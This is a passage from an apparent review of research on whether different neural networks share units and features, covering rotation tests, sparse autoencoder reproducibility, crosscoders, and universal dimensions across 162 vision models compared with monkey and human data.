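Here rᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i in one network and unit j in the other, and Pᵢⱼ is the weight given to that pair. If the networks have N and M units, the weights for each unit in the first must add up to 1/N, and those for each unit in the second to 1/M. When N equals M, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing. The large network that contains copies of two unrelated small ones scores 0.5 with each of them instead of a perfect 1.

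Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the search for shared axes to brains. They found consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same sense. They also found that these axes have practical advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that networks also develop units selective for particular categories, even though they have no knowledge of the importance to people that might explain the brain's units for faces or food.

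The nonlinear function applied to each unit makes the axes matter within one network, but it does not by itself explain why two networks should have the same axes. *Contravariance Theory* offers an argument for minimal networks trained on hard tasks. If two such networks agree at the output up to a linear map, their axes must agree one layer earlier. Repeating this step extends the agreement back through the network.

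Language models are a harder test of whether units match, because the argument from nonlinearity doesn't apply to their *residual stream*. This is a running total to which each block of layers adds its output, and no nonlinear function acts on its units one at a time. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether its axes match anyway in 12 language models from six families. They showed the models 627 sentences and paired each unit in one model with its best partner in another, using some of the sentences to choose the pairs and others to score them. This greedy matching favours large networks, but rotation doesn't change the number of units, so comparing the scores before and after rotation is fair.

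The average correlation between partners was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is tiny, but the original axes scored higher in all 12 pairs of models. The best rotation that de Varda and colleagues found scored far higher than both. They call the axes "partially canonical" and note that the original axes of vision networks and sensory cortex come much closer to the best rotation. Li and colleagues were therefore right that networks share subspaces more than axes, but the axes are not arbitrary.

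De Varda and colleagues suspect that the residual stream inherits its axes from the feed-forward layers. If a few feed-forward units supply most of the input to one residual unit, that unit will respond much as they do. Adam, the algorithm commonly used to train these models, may encourage this because it scales the update to each weight separately. They have not yet tested this explanation.

### The shared-artefact objection

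Retraining a network from new random weights keeps the same design, data and training algorithm, any of which could produce the same artefact each time. GPT-2's vocabulary has separate tokens for "on" with and without a capital letter or a preceding space, and Gurnee and colleagues found recurring units that treat such variants differently. These units are real, but they recur at least partly because engineers gave every copy the same vocabulary.

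Comparisons across architectures partly answer the objection that axes agree mainly because the networks share a design. Khosla and Williams's rotation result also held between ResNet20 and VGG16, which have different architectures. De Varda and colleagues compared one Pythia model with a second Pythia trained from a different random start, and with models from other families, including Mamba, whose design is fundamentally different from the rest. The two Pythias had the highest score overall, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it lowered the others'. If the shared design were the main reason for the agreement, rotation should have lowered the Pythias' score the most. The agreement is mostly learned, since the advantage of the original axes in pairs of Pythia models averaged 0.003 before training, which was not distinguishable from zero, and grew to 0.014 by the end of training.

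Shared training data are harder to rule out as an explanation for the matches. When Khosla and Williams varied the training images, they used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets drawn from the same larger collection of tiny photographs. In *Rosetta Neurons*, all the networks that analyse images learned from ImageNet except CLIP, which learned from images and captions collected from the web. CLIP's matches are therefore better evidence that shared training data aren't the cause. But when the generator also learned from ImageNet, even CLIP is compared on ImageNet-like pictures, and concepts that are unusually prominent in ImageNet are more likely to be found.

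A brain does not share a language model's training set or training algorithm. De Varda and colleagues matched language-model units to individual voxels in people who read the same sentences. Rotating the models' axes reduced the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, with a reduction for all 12 models. This drop is hard to explain as an artefact of engineering. But the correlations are very low even with the original axes, and a voxel pools the activity of many neurons, so these matches can't be used to confirm a particular feature.

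Khosla and Williams found a clearer benefit of soft matching in vision. With regression, four image classifiers predicted three high-level visual pathways about equally well. Soft matching showed that the classifiers fit the ventral pathway best, which neuroscientists associate with recognising objects. It also showed that convolutional networks matched that pathway better than transformers did. A more flexible comparison, such as regression, can therefore miss information in the responses of individual units about how brain-like a network is.

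Most of this evidence is averaged over whole layers, so it could hold even if a particular matched unit were an artefact. To argue that a single unit is not an artefact, researchers need to find its counterpart in a network built differently and trained on different data. Gurnee and colleagues' position neurons come closer than most to meeting this standard, because other researchers had already found similar units in OPT, a separate family of language models with a different activation function.

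## Matching sparse features between language models

Most units in a language model have no close partner in a retrained copy. If superposition is the reason, the latents of a sparse autoencoder should match better than units, because each latent is supposed to represent one feature. But an autoencoder is also trained from random starting weights. When a latent has no partner in a second language model, that model may lack the feature, or its autoencoder may have divided up similar activity differently. Training two autoencoders on the same network separates these explanations, since any disagreement between them must come from the autoencoders.

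### Two autoencoders on the same network

Two autoencoders trained on the same layer have latents whose directions lie in the same space, so researchers can compare two latents by the cosine of the angle between their directions. The cosine is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed.

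Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one pairing, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each pairing. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, but it is far above chance, because in this layer's 768 dimensions the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given latent.

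Only 42% of the latents were shared. The figure was 30% for a pair of autoencoders with about 131,000 latents each, trained on a layer of the larger model Llama 3 8B. Letting several latents match the same partner hardly changed the result, so the one-to-one rule does not explain the low overlap. The share of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly as more autoencoders were added. With nine trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one autoencoder had no counterpart in the other eight.

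Many of these "orphan" latents have a clear meaning, so a latent that makes sense to people may not recur even within one network. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent and scored the description by how well it predicted where the latent was active. Latents that recurred in more autoencoders scored higher on average, but many orphans also scored well. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words.

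The agreement also depends on how the autoencoder enforces sparsity. An *L1* autoencoder is penalized in proportion to the total activation of its latents. A *TopK* autoencoder keeps the k most active latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, with no penalty on the size of the activations it keeps. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between L1 autoencoders than between TopK ones, and earlier researchers had reported over 90% agreement between L1 autoencoders trained on GPT-2, though with smaller dictionaries. Overlap fell when the dictionary was larger or k was higher, and it rose with longer training.

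Agreement between autoencoders can also be misleading if they share a random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. An earlier study had matched latents between neighbouring layers of those models with good results, and Paulo and Belrose suspect the shared seed was partly responsible. A fair test of recurrence therefore needs separate seeds for the autoencoders as well as for the networks.

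### Splitting, combining and absorption

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. For each latent in a larger dictionary, they found the highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in a smaller one, then tested the effect of inserting the latent into the smaller dictionary.

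Insertions with a cosine below 0.7 usually improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller dictionary had missed something. Those above 0.7 usually made it worse, because the smaller dictionary already covered that information and the reconstruction now included it twice. For two Gemma Scope autoencoders, the dividing line was set at 0.4 instead. A cosine of 0.5 would count as a match in Gemma but as new information in GPT-2, so a threshold chosen for one model can't simply be reused for another.

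Latents in a larger dictionary that overlap with those in a smaller one often come from *splitting*, where one latent becomes several. Leask and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a latent for base64 text (a way of encoding data as letters and digits) became three in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. One-to-one matching can pair the original with only one of the three, even though together they still cover what it represented.

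Larger dictionaries also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, uses two of them to represent a blue square, but a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, uses a single latent. The larger dictionary is sparser, so training favours it even if the network represents colour and shape separately. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

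The 0.7 threshold gives inconsistent results for latents that combine features. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and equally strong, the direction for "blue square" has a cosine of 0.71 with each, just enough to match either. An equal mixture of three perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so it matches none of them.

In *absorption*, a general latent goes silent wherever a more specific one is active. Paulo and Belrose mention a latent for words that start with L, which may fail to respond to "lion" if the dictionary has a separate latent for that word. To see why, suppose the network adds one unit of an "L" direction for each of three words, and one unit of a perpendicular "lion" direction for "lion". Dictionaries A and B both reconstruct this perfectly:

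| Word | A: starts with L | A: lion | B: starts with L | B: lion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| lemon | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| lion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

In B, the "lion" latent's direction is the sum of the two original directions, scaled to length 1. B uses three activations where A uses four, and its total activation is lower (3.41 against 4), so B is sparser by both measures. But B's first latent now detects L-words with an odd exception, "lion".

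Whether A and B contain the same features depends on what one compares. Their "starts with L" latents have identical directions but are active on different words, while their "lion" latents are active on the same word but have directions with a cosine of only 0.71. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that even when both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, two latents can have identical directions and never be active together, or be active in perfect proportion and have perpendicular directions. They also compare how removing each latent changes the model's output, which comes closest to testing whether the network uses the two in the same way. If the output depends linearly on the layer, the similarity of these changes equals the similarity of the activations multiplied by the cosine of the directions after the rest of the network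 has transformed them. Latents that are never active together then score zero, even if their directions are identical.

Suvorikova and colleagues replace the yes-or-no match with *optimal transport*. They give each latent a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared activation, then look for a plan that moves the weights of one dictionary onto the other. Moving weight between two latents carries a larger penalty the more their activations differ, and the best plan has the lowest total penalty. In the example, if the three words are equally common, the latents in A have weights of 3/4 and 1/4, and those in B have 1/2 each. The best plan moves two thirds of the weight of A's "starts with L" latent to B's "starts with L" latent, and the remaining third, which is the part that was absorbed, to B's "lion" latent.

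They then applied the method to autoencoders trained with different seeds on a very small language model of children's stories. Two latents from different autoencoders both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigned 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight. A simple count of matches would not show this overlap. The result also depends on the texts used, unlike cosine similarities between decoder vectors. All ten pairs of autoencoders agreed slightly less on stories about families than on stories about animals.

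### More training data, and one dominant direction

Autoencoders might disagree because researchers stop training them too early. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma-2-2B in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They used Paulo and Belrose's matching rule to compare autoencoders trained on fewer tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. In the table, "same partner" means that the encoder and decoder pairings agree, and "shared" means that both cosines also exceed 0.7. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs instead of for each input.

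| Autoencoder | Training tokens | Same partner | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| L1 | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| L1 | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

More data clearly helps. But the autoencoders trained on 25 or 50 million tokens already reconstructed the model's activity about as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found reproducible features.

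The figures in the "same partner" column may be too high. Ghosh and colleagues print three matched pairs as examples, and two of them have the same index number in both dictionaries. Latents have no natural order, so this would be very unlikely unless the autoencoders started from the same random weights. If they did, some of the agreement may come from those shared starting weights. One of the two pairs has an average cosine below 0.2, and its latents are described differently, one as the word "average" in statistical text and the other as mathematical formatting.

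Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the amount of data grows, an autoencoder trained on a fraction of it and one trained on all of it will converge on the same directions. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible dictionary and that all the best dictionaries contain the same features. The second assumption is identifiability, so we can rely on more data to determine the features only if a single set of features is best under the training objective.

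Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, traced part of the disagreement to a few activations that, in many language models, are so large that they dominate all the others. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. They ranked latents by how much ablating each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, the top-ranked latents were less reproducible than random ones. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in an autoencoder with another seed, compared with about 27 of a random 50. A latent counted as matched if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of any latent in the other autoencoder.

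An autoencoder can build the dominant direction, v, in many ways. One dictionary might have a single latent along v. Another might have two latents, along 0.5v + 0.87u and 0.5v − 0.87u, where u is any direction perpendicular to v. The u components cancel when both latents are equally active. A third dictionary might replace u with a different perpendicular direction. All three reconstruct v perfectly, and TopK has no penalty that favors one over another, as long as the number of active latents stays within the limit. Yet a latent from the second dictionary and one from the third can have a cosine of only 0.25.

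This also explains why such latents look important. If a researcher ablates one of the pair, nothing cancels the part of the other that is perpendicular to v, and the error spreads through the rest of the model. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only this perpendicular part of each top latent, which caused 88% to 100% of the damage of removing the whole latent. The damage therefore comes largely from the way the autoencoder rebuilt the activity, rather than from the network's use of a feature, which ablation is supposed to show.

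In the affected models, removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of matched latents in the top 50, the ones researchers are most likely to study, from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK had a similar effect in GPT-2, where the share rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The penalty favors the single latent in the example, which rebuilds v with an activation of 1, over the pair, which needs a total activation of 2. But across whole dictionaries, the share of matched latents stayed between 44% and 68% after the dominant direction was removed, so much of the general disagreement remains unexplained.

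### How superposition can hide a real match

Despite these problems, comparing latents may still be better than comparing units. Suppose two networks contain exactly the same features, uncorrelated and equally variable, but combine them differently in their units. As Longon and colleagues show, if a unit in one network responds to a single feature and a unit in the other responds to an equal mixture of n features that includes it, the two units correlate at

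r = 1/√n

The correlation is 0.58 for a mixture of three features and 0.45 for a mixture of five. The second value is below the cut-off of 0.5 that Li and colleagues used for image classifiers. Two units that each mix two features and have one in common correlate at 0.5.

Longon and colleagues tested this argument with toy networks that stored up to 64 known features in fewer units. Pairs with different seeds packed the same features in different ways. Replacing the units with autoencoder latents sharply raised the soft matching score for networks with 16 or 32 units but lowered it for networks with 8, perhaps because those networks had kept fewer features in common. The researchers then compared image classifiers trained twice on ImageNet. Latents matched better than units in a deep layer of ResNet50 and in both tested layers of a vision transformer, but worse in an intermediate layer of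 ResNet50. They suggest that the features in that layer were already fairly well separated, so the autoencoder's errors outweighed the benefit of separating them further.

RSA, CKA and regression have the same weakness, even though they don't depend on matching single units. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, consider two networks that store the same n features in m units each. The activity of each network is y = Az, where z lists the strengths of the features and the matrix A describes how the network packs them. If the features are uncorrelated with equal variance, then with enough inputs both linear CKA and a common form of RSA approach

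score ≈ tr(G₁G₂) / √(tr(G₁²) · tr(G₂²)), where G = AᵀA

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and each entry of G measures how much two features overlap in the units. The formula no longer contains the feature strengths z, so it compares only the two packings. If both packings are random, independent and Gaussian, the expected score is roughly m/(m + n + 1).

If two networks store the same 1,000 features in 100 units each, their expected score is 100/1,101, or about 0.09, even though they share every feature. Packing the features this way need not lose any information. Compressed sensing theory shows that if only k of the n features are active at a time, one can recover them all from a number of units on the order of k ln(n/k). With ten of the 1,000 features active, k ln(n/k) is about 46.

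The score can even rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. Suppose two other networks each have 500 units and 1,000 features but share only half of their features. The same calculation gives half of 500/1,501, or about 0.17, which is nearly twice the score of the first pair, which shared every feature. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations with random packings.

The effect is probably weaker in real networks. If training pushes two networks towards similar axes, as the rotation experiments suggest, their packings are not independent and the similarity score will fall less. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that real features tend to occur together. Their formula still shows why a low score alone can't establish that two networks have different features.

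Regression can correct for a difference in how two networks pack features into their units if the features of one network have already been separated. Longon and colleagues found that autoencoder latents from one image classifier usually predicted the units of another better than the first classifier's units did. Replacing units with latents also improved predictions of one person's fMRI responses to photographs, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer. But when they used latents for both classifiers, regression scores were mostly lower than with units. They suspect that the errors of the two autoencoders add up.

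### One dictionary for two networks

Latents from different networks can't be matched by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, because the directions lie in different spaces that may not have the same number of dimensions. Researchers can instead compare when latents are active on the same text, or compare the spaces that the latents span. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) is an early example for language models. According to Ghosh and colleagues, it found that these spaces are similar across language models. This is a weaker result than a match between individual latents.

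A *crosscoder* avoids matching altogether by learning a single dictionary for two networks. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. The encoder receives the activity of both networks on the same token and produces one list of latent activations, f₁, f₂ and so on. Each latent has two decoder vectors, one for each network. Training minimises

loss = ‖a − â‖² + ‖b − b̂‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼᴬ‖ + ‖dⱼᴮ‖)

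Here a and b are the activities of the two networks, â and b̂ are the reconstructions, dⱼᴬ and dⱼᴮ are the decoder vectors of latent j, and λ sets the strength of the L1 penalty. Researchers classify a latent as shared if its two decoder vectors have similar lengths, and as specific to one network if the length of its vector for the other network is close to zero.

Researchers can use the method to study what changes when a developer trains a base language model to be a chat assistant. But *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) repeated the original comparison and found that most latents that looked specific to the chat model were artefacts of the L1 penalty.

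Shrinkage can cause this. Suppose a single latent represents a feature that has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model. If the feature has strength s in a model and the latent contributes c to that model's reconstruction, the loss for that model is (s − c)² + λc, which is lowest at c = s − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.5, the contribution is 0.75 in the chat model and zero in the base model. The latent then looks specific to the chat model, although the base model has the feature too.

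A shared feature can also end up as two latents, one for each network. The L1 penalty on a shared latent with activation f is f(‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖). Two separate latents, each with the same activation and one of the two vectors, have a total penalty of f‖dᴬ‖ + f‖dᴮ‖, which is the same, so the L1 penalty doesn't favor the shared latent. BatchTopK does, because it limits the number of active latents and the separate version needs two.

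*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* uses two ratios to detect both problems. The first measures how much of a supposedly chat-specific latent remains in the part of the base model's activity that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. The second measures how much of it is already present in the base model's reconstruction through other latents. The paper counts a latent as chat-specific only if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5. Most candidates from the L1 crosscoder failed this test, while most from a BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

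Switching to BatchTopK is not a complete solution, however. Delisle and Tan found that in models with a strongly dominant direction, the top 50 latents of ordinary BatchTopK autoencoders were less reproducible than the dictionary as a whole. With an L1 penalty, at least 95% of the top 50 recurred in every model. An L1 penalty therefore stabilises the important latents in an autoencoder, even though it creates false differences in a crosscoder. The dominant direction also makes crosscoder latents less reproducible. When Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, only 3% to 4% of the top 50 latents recurred with another seed. After they removed the dominant direction from both inputs, 83% to 93% did.

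A *universal sparse autoencoder*, the design of Thasarathan and colleagues (2025), also has one dictionary for several networks, but its encoders take activity from one network at a time. Liu and colleagues used a loss of this kind for pairs of vision models, including DINO and CLIP:

loss = Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖yᵢ − ŷᵢⱼ‖²

Here yᵢ is the activity of network i, and ŷᵢⱼ is its reconstruction from latents that the encoder computed from network j. When i and j differ, the latents have to reconstruct one network's activity from the other's alone. A feature that only one network has doesn't reduce that part of the loss, so training favours shared features. This design is therefore less suitable than a crosscoder for finding differences, but it lets a researcher compute the same latent from each network separately and check whether it is active on the same inputs. A crosscoder's activations come from both networks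 at once, so they don't provide this check. Researchers have nevertheless applied crosscoders to very different systems, including a language model and a human brain.

In most of Liu and colleagues' comparisons between pairs of vision models, latents computed from one model predicted the other's activity better than the first model's raw activity did. They take this as consistent with superposition in real networks. But they had trained the latents partly to make that prediction, using a nonlinear encoder and twice as many latents as units, so some improvement over a linear regression on raw activity was likely even without superposition. Longon and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way, because they trained each autoencoder on one network alone and included autoencoders with random weights as a control.

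### Whether the networks or the tool disagree

When two autoencoders given identical activity share only 30% to 42% of their latents, differences between networks cannot explain the mismatch. A similarly low share between two different language models would therefore be weak evidence that the models have different features. The share within a single network serves as a noise ceiling. If 42% of latents recurred across seeds in each of two networks, and 30% recurred between the networks, the between-network share would be about 70% of what the method could be expected to find. Both comparisons must use the same matching rule, so a study that matches latents between networks by their activations needs a control that matches them by activations within each network.

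Latents can go unmatched for different reasons. Those that Delisle and Tan traced to the dominant direction were a fault of training, and largely disappeared when they changed it. Others may reflect a real ambiguity. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), whose work is described by Delisle and Tan and by Ghosh and colleagues, found that latents that fail to recur individually often lie in small subspaces that do recur, and that the stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Splitting and absorption would produce this pattern, since different dictionaries would divide the same region in different ways. Li and colleagues saw something similar in image classifiers, where groups of units often matched better than individual units.

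If several divisions fit the activity in such a subspace equally well, a better autoencoder would return one of them more consistently without showing that the network uses it. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard an autoencoder's latents as a useful way to divide up activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses. Much of the disagreement measured so far therefore comes from the autoencoders, and how much the networks themselves differ is unknown. A latent has passed a demanding test if it recurs across seeds within each of two networks and then between the networks, but one that appears in only one dictionary may still correspond to something both networks represent.

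## Features that recur across 162 vision models

Two autoencoders trained on the same network often find different features, so it is hard to use autoencoders to tell whether two networks have different features. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 image models without using autoencoders or matching units. They described each model only by which images it represents as similar.

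### Describing every model by the same images

The images come from THINGS, a database of everyday-object photographs that common training sets don't include. Mahner and colleagues took 12 photographs from each of 1,854 categories, or 22,248 in all, and recorded the activity of each model's penultimate layer. Of the 162 models, 99 are convolutional networks, 51 are transformers and 12 have other designs. Some were trained to classify photographs, some to match them with captions, and some without labels.

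For every two images i and j, the researchers converted the distance between a model's responses into a similarity between 0 and 1:

Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here zᵢ is the layer's activity on image i, and σ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. They then looked for a table W that makes WWᵀ as close as possible to S, where W has one row per image, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a *dimension*, and its 22,248 numbers give the strength of that dimension in each image. Two images come out as similar if they are strong on the same dimensions. One dimension might be strong for food, and another for round objects.

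Researchers can't directly compare directions in different models, but they can compare any two dimensions in W entry by entry, because each dimension has one entry per image and the images are the same for every model. Like RSA, the method uses only the distances between images, so it ignores any information in the models' axes.

Requiring the entries of W to be nonnegative helps determine the dimensions. Without this constraint, rotating the columns of W would leave WWᵀ unchanged, so the 50 dimensions would be arbitrary. A rotation usually makes some entries negative, so the constraint excludes most of the alternatives, though it doesn't guarantee a single solution. Mahner and colleagues ran the factorization from five random starts for each model and kept the result that agreed best with the others.

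### Scoring a dimension against 161 other models

To compare two models, the researchers paired their dimensions one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm, using the squared cosine between the two lists of numbers as the measure of agreement. The universality of dimension k in model m is its average agreement with its partners in the other models:

universality(m, k) = 1/(M − 1) · Σ cos²(wₘ,ₖ , wₘ′,π₍ₖ₎)

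The sum runs over every other model m′, π(k) is the partner of k in that model, and M is 162.

The raw score overstates similarity, because lists without negative numbers have some similarity even when they are unrelated. Suppose two unrelated dimensions each have strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their cosine is about 0.75, so the squared cosine is about 0.56. If each is equally strong on a random 5% of the images and zero on the rest, the squared cosine is about 0.0025. Without a correction, dimensions that are active on most images would look more universal than sparse ones.

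Mahner and colleagues therefore repeated the matching 1,000 times, each time shuffling the order of the images in the other model's table. They took the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as a threshold a, and replaced each raw score s with (s − a)/(1 − a), or with zero if that was negative. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.5.

The average score doesn't show how matches are distributed across models. A dimension would score 0.5 if half of the other models matched it perfectly and the rest not at all, but also if every other model matched it moderately well.

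### Which dimensions recur

Across the 8,100 dimensions, universality ranged from almost zero to 0.54, with a mean of about 0.2. As a ceiling, the researchers used the agreement between factorizations of the same model from different random starts, which had a median of 0.84. The most universal dimension reached 64% of that median. Retraining each model from new random weights would probably lower the ceiling, which measures only the instability of the factorization.

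Random noise and the principal components of the raw pixels both scored about 0.03 against the trained models, roughly the floor of the measure, so the scores don't simply reflect the images. Untrained networks scored 0.047 against the trained models. But when Mahner and colleagues compared untrained networks with one another, the average was 0.223, slightly higher than among the trained models. Passing the same images through random weights can evidently produce shared dimensions, so recurrence alone doesn't show that networks have learned something.

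To find out what the dimensions mean, the researchers picked 1,059 representative ones and showed online participants the 64 images on which each was strongest. Participants chose whether the images shared an object or concept, a visual appearance, both, or neither. They found no clear theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. For 80% of the most universal dimensions, they judged that the images shared an object or concept, with or without a shared appearance.

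These labels are only moderately reliable. When the researchers split the raters of a dimension into two groups, the groups typically chose the same majority label in 57% of splits. But tests without human raters gave a similar result. Dimensions that could be predicted from the meanings of the category names tended to be more universal. How well a dimension could be predicted from simple image statistics, such as contrast and colour, was unrelated to its universality. The most universal tenth of dimensions varied mainly between categories (78% of the variance), whereas the least universal tenth varied mainly among photographs of the same category (71%).

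The penultimate layer of a classifier comes just before the category label, so concepts might dominate there for that reason alone. Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis at three earlier depths, comparing each dimension with dimensions at the same depth in other models. The last two columns of the table give the correlations between a dimension's universality and two measures: the share of raters who found it interpretable and the share who saw a shared concept in it.

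| Depth | Mean universality | Correlation with interpretability | Correlation with shared concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.377 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Middle | 0.349 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Late | 0.243 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Penultimate | 0.196 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Universal dimensions were easier to interpret at every depth, but the link with concepts was much stronger towards the output. In the early layers, raters saw a shared concept in only about 17% of dimensions.

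This is good evidence that recurrence and meaning go together on average, but a low score can also come from the method. When Mahner and colleagues reran the factorization on the same model, agreement between runs was only 0.23 for some dimensions. Such a dimension would score low even if every other model had the same feature, and it might also look incoherent to raters because the factorization had separated it badly. They don't divide each score by the maximum that dimension could reach, so part of the difference between universal and model-specific dimensions may reflect how well the method recovers them.

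### Whether a model's design explains its score

Mahner and colleagues also averaged the scores of each model's 50 dimensions and compared models that differed mainly in one respect. They conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. This conclusion is better supported for architecture and the amount of data than for the training objective.

Among 64 models trained to classify the same ImageNet images, architecture had no significant effect on universality. Neither did training on a much larger version of ImageNet, though that comparison included only six models per group. Universality was also unrelated to a model's size or accuracy on ImageNet.

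The training objective had a clear effect among 25 networks that shared an architecture and training images but were each trained on a different visual task. All of them scored low, but those trained to recognise objects or scenes scored higher than those trained on tasks such as removing noise, and the type of task accounted for about 60% of the variance. Among ten models trained without labels, those that learned by a contrastive method (roughly, by learning which images or groups of images belong together) scored 1.76 standard deviations higher than the others. This difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but with only ten models, that is weak evidence that the method has no effect.

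Training data may matter when its content is very narrow. Among four networks that differed only in their training images, the one trained on faces scored 0.056, the one trained on places scored 0.086, and the two trained on broad collections of objects scored 0.102 and 0.106. Seven CLIP models trained on different large web collections varied less than seven randomly chosen models usually would. These models also share an architecture and an objective, which may help explain their similarity.

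A universality score depends on which models are compared. More than a third of the 162 learned the same ImageNet classification task, and Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their set favours systems built for tasks people find useful. The ranking of models stayed fairly stable when they scored each model only against models of other architectures (a rank correlation of 0.83 with the original) or used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in cluttered scenes (0.81). Neither test removes the bias towards everyday objects in the training sets and test images.

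### Monkeys, people and other measures of recurrence

If dimensions recur because they reflect the visual world, animals that see the same world should share them. Mahner and colleagues tested this with recordings from two macaques as they viewed the same 22,248 photographs. The recordings came from the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, and each pools the spikes of several neurons near an electrode. The researchers used regression to predict these responses from each model's 50 dimensions, which is a looser test than predicting individual model units from neurons.

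Models with more universal dimensions predicted the recordings better, with a correlation of 0.74 across models, rising to 0.91 at the late depth. Within each model, the 25 most universal dimensions also predicted the recordings better than the other 25. Trained models' predictions correlated with the recordings at 0.355 on average, about half the typical noise ceiling in one monkey (0.71) and less than half in the other (0.83).

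The human data come from about 4.6 million trials in which people saw three objects and chose the odd one out. The researchers predicted each choice from how similar the objects were on a model's dimensions. Predictions from the universal half of the dimensions were right on 42% of trials, and those from the model-specific half on 37%. Guessing would give 33%, so neither half captured much of what people based their choices on.

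Untrained networks serve as a control. A dimension's universality across these networks was unrelated to how well it predicted the monkey recordings (a correlation of 0.06), but it did predict human choices (0.67). The link between universality and the monkey recordings therefore seems to depend on training, while the link with human choices may come partly from the images and the architectures.

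Mahner and colleagues also tested nine models that had received further training to agree with human judgements of similarity. Average universality across the nine rose from 0.203 to 0.258, with increases in eight of them, and predictions of monkey and human data also improved. This suggests that making a model more human-like makes it more like other models. However, the further training had the models imitate a teacher network that had been adjusted to human judgements. Imitating another network could raise universality on its own, so a fairer control would be to train the same models to imitate an unadjusted teacher.

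An earlier comparison with human brains reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, examined more than 200,000 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of a layer's activity varies along them. They used three groups of trained networks:

- 20 copies of one classifier with different random starting weights
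- 19 classifiers with different architectures
- 9 networks with the same architecture but different training tasks

A component's universality was a measure of how well regression could predict its activity from the other networks in the group. It was calculated as the correlation between the component's predicted and actual activity, averaged across those networks. Brain similarity was calculated the same way, except that the predictions were based on fMRI responses from eight people who had each viewed the same 872 photographs.

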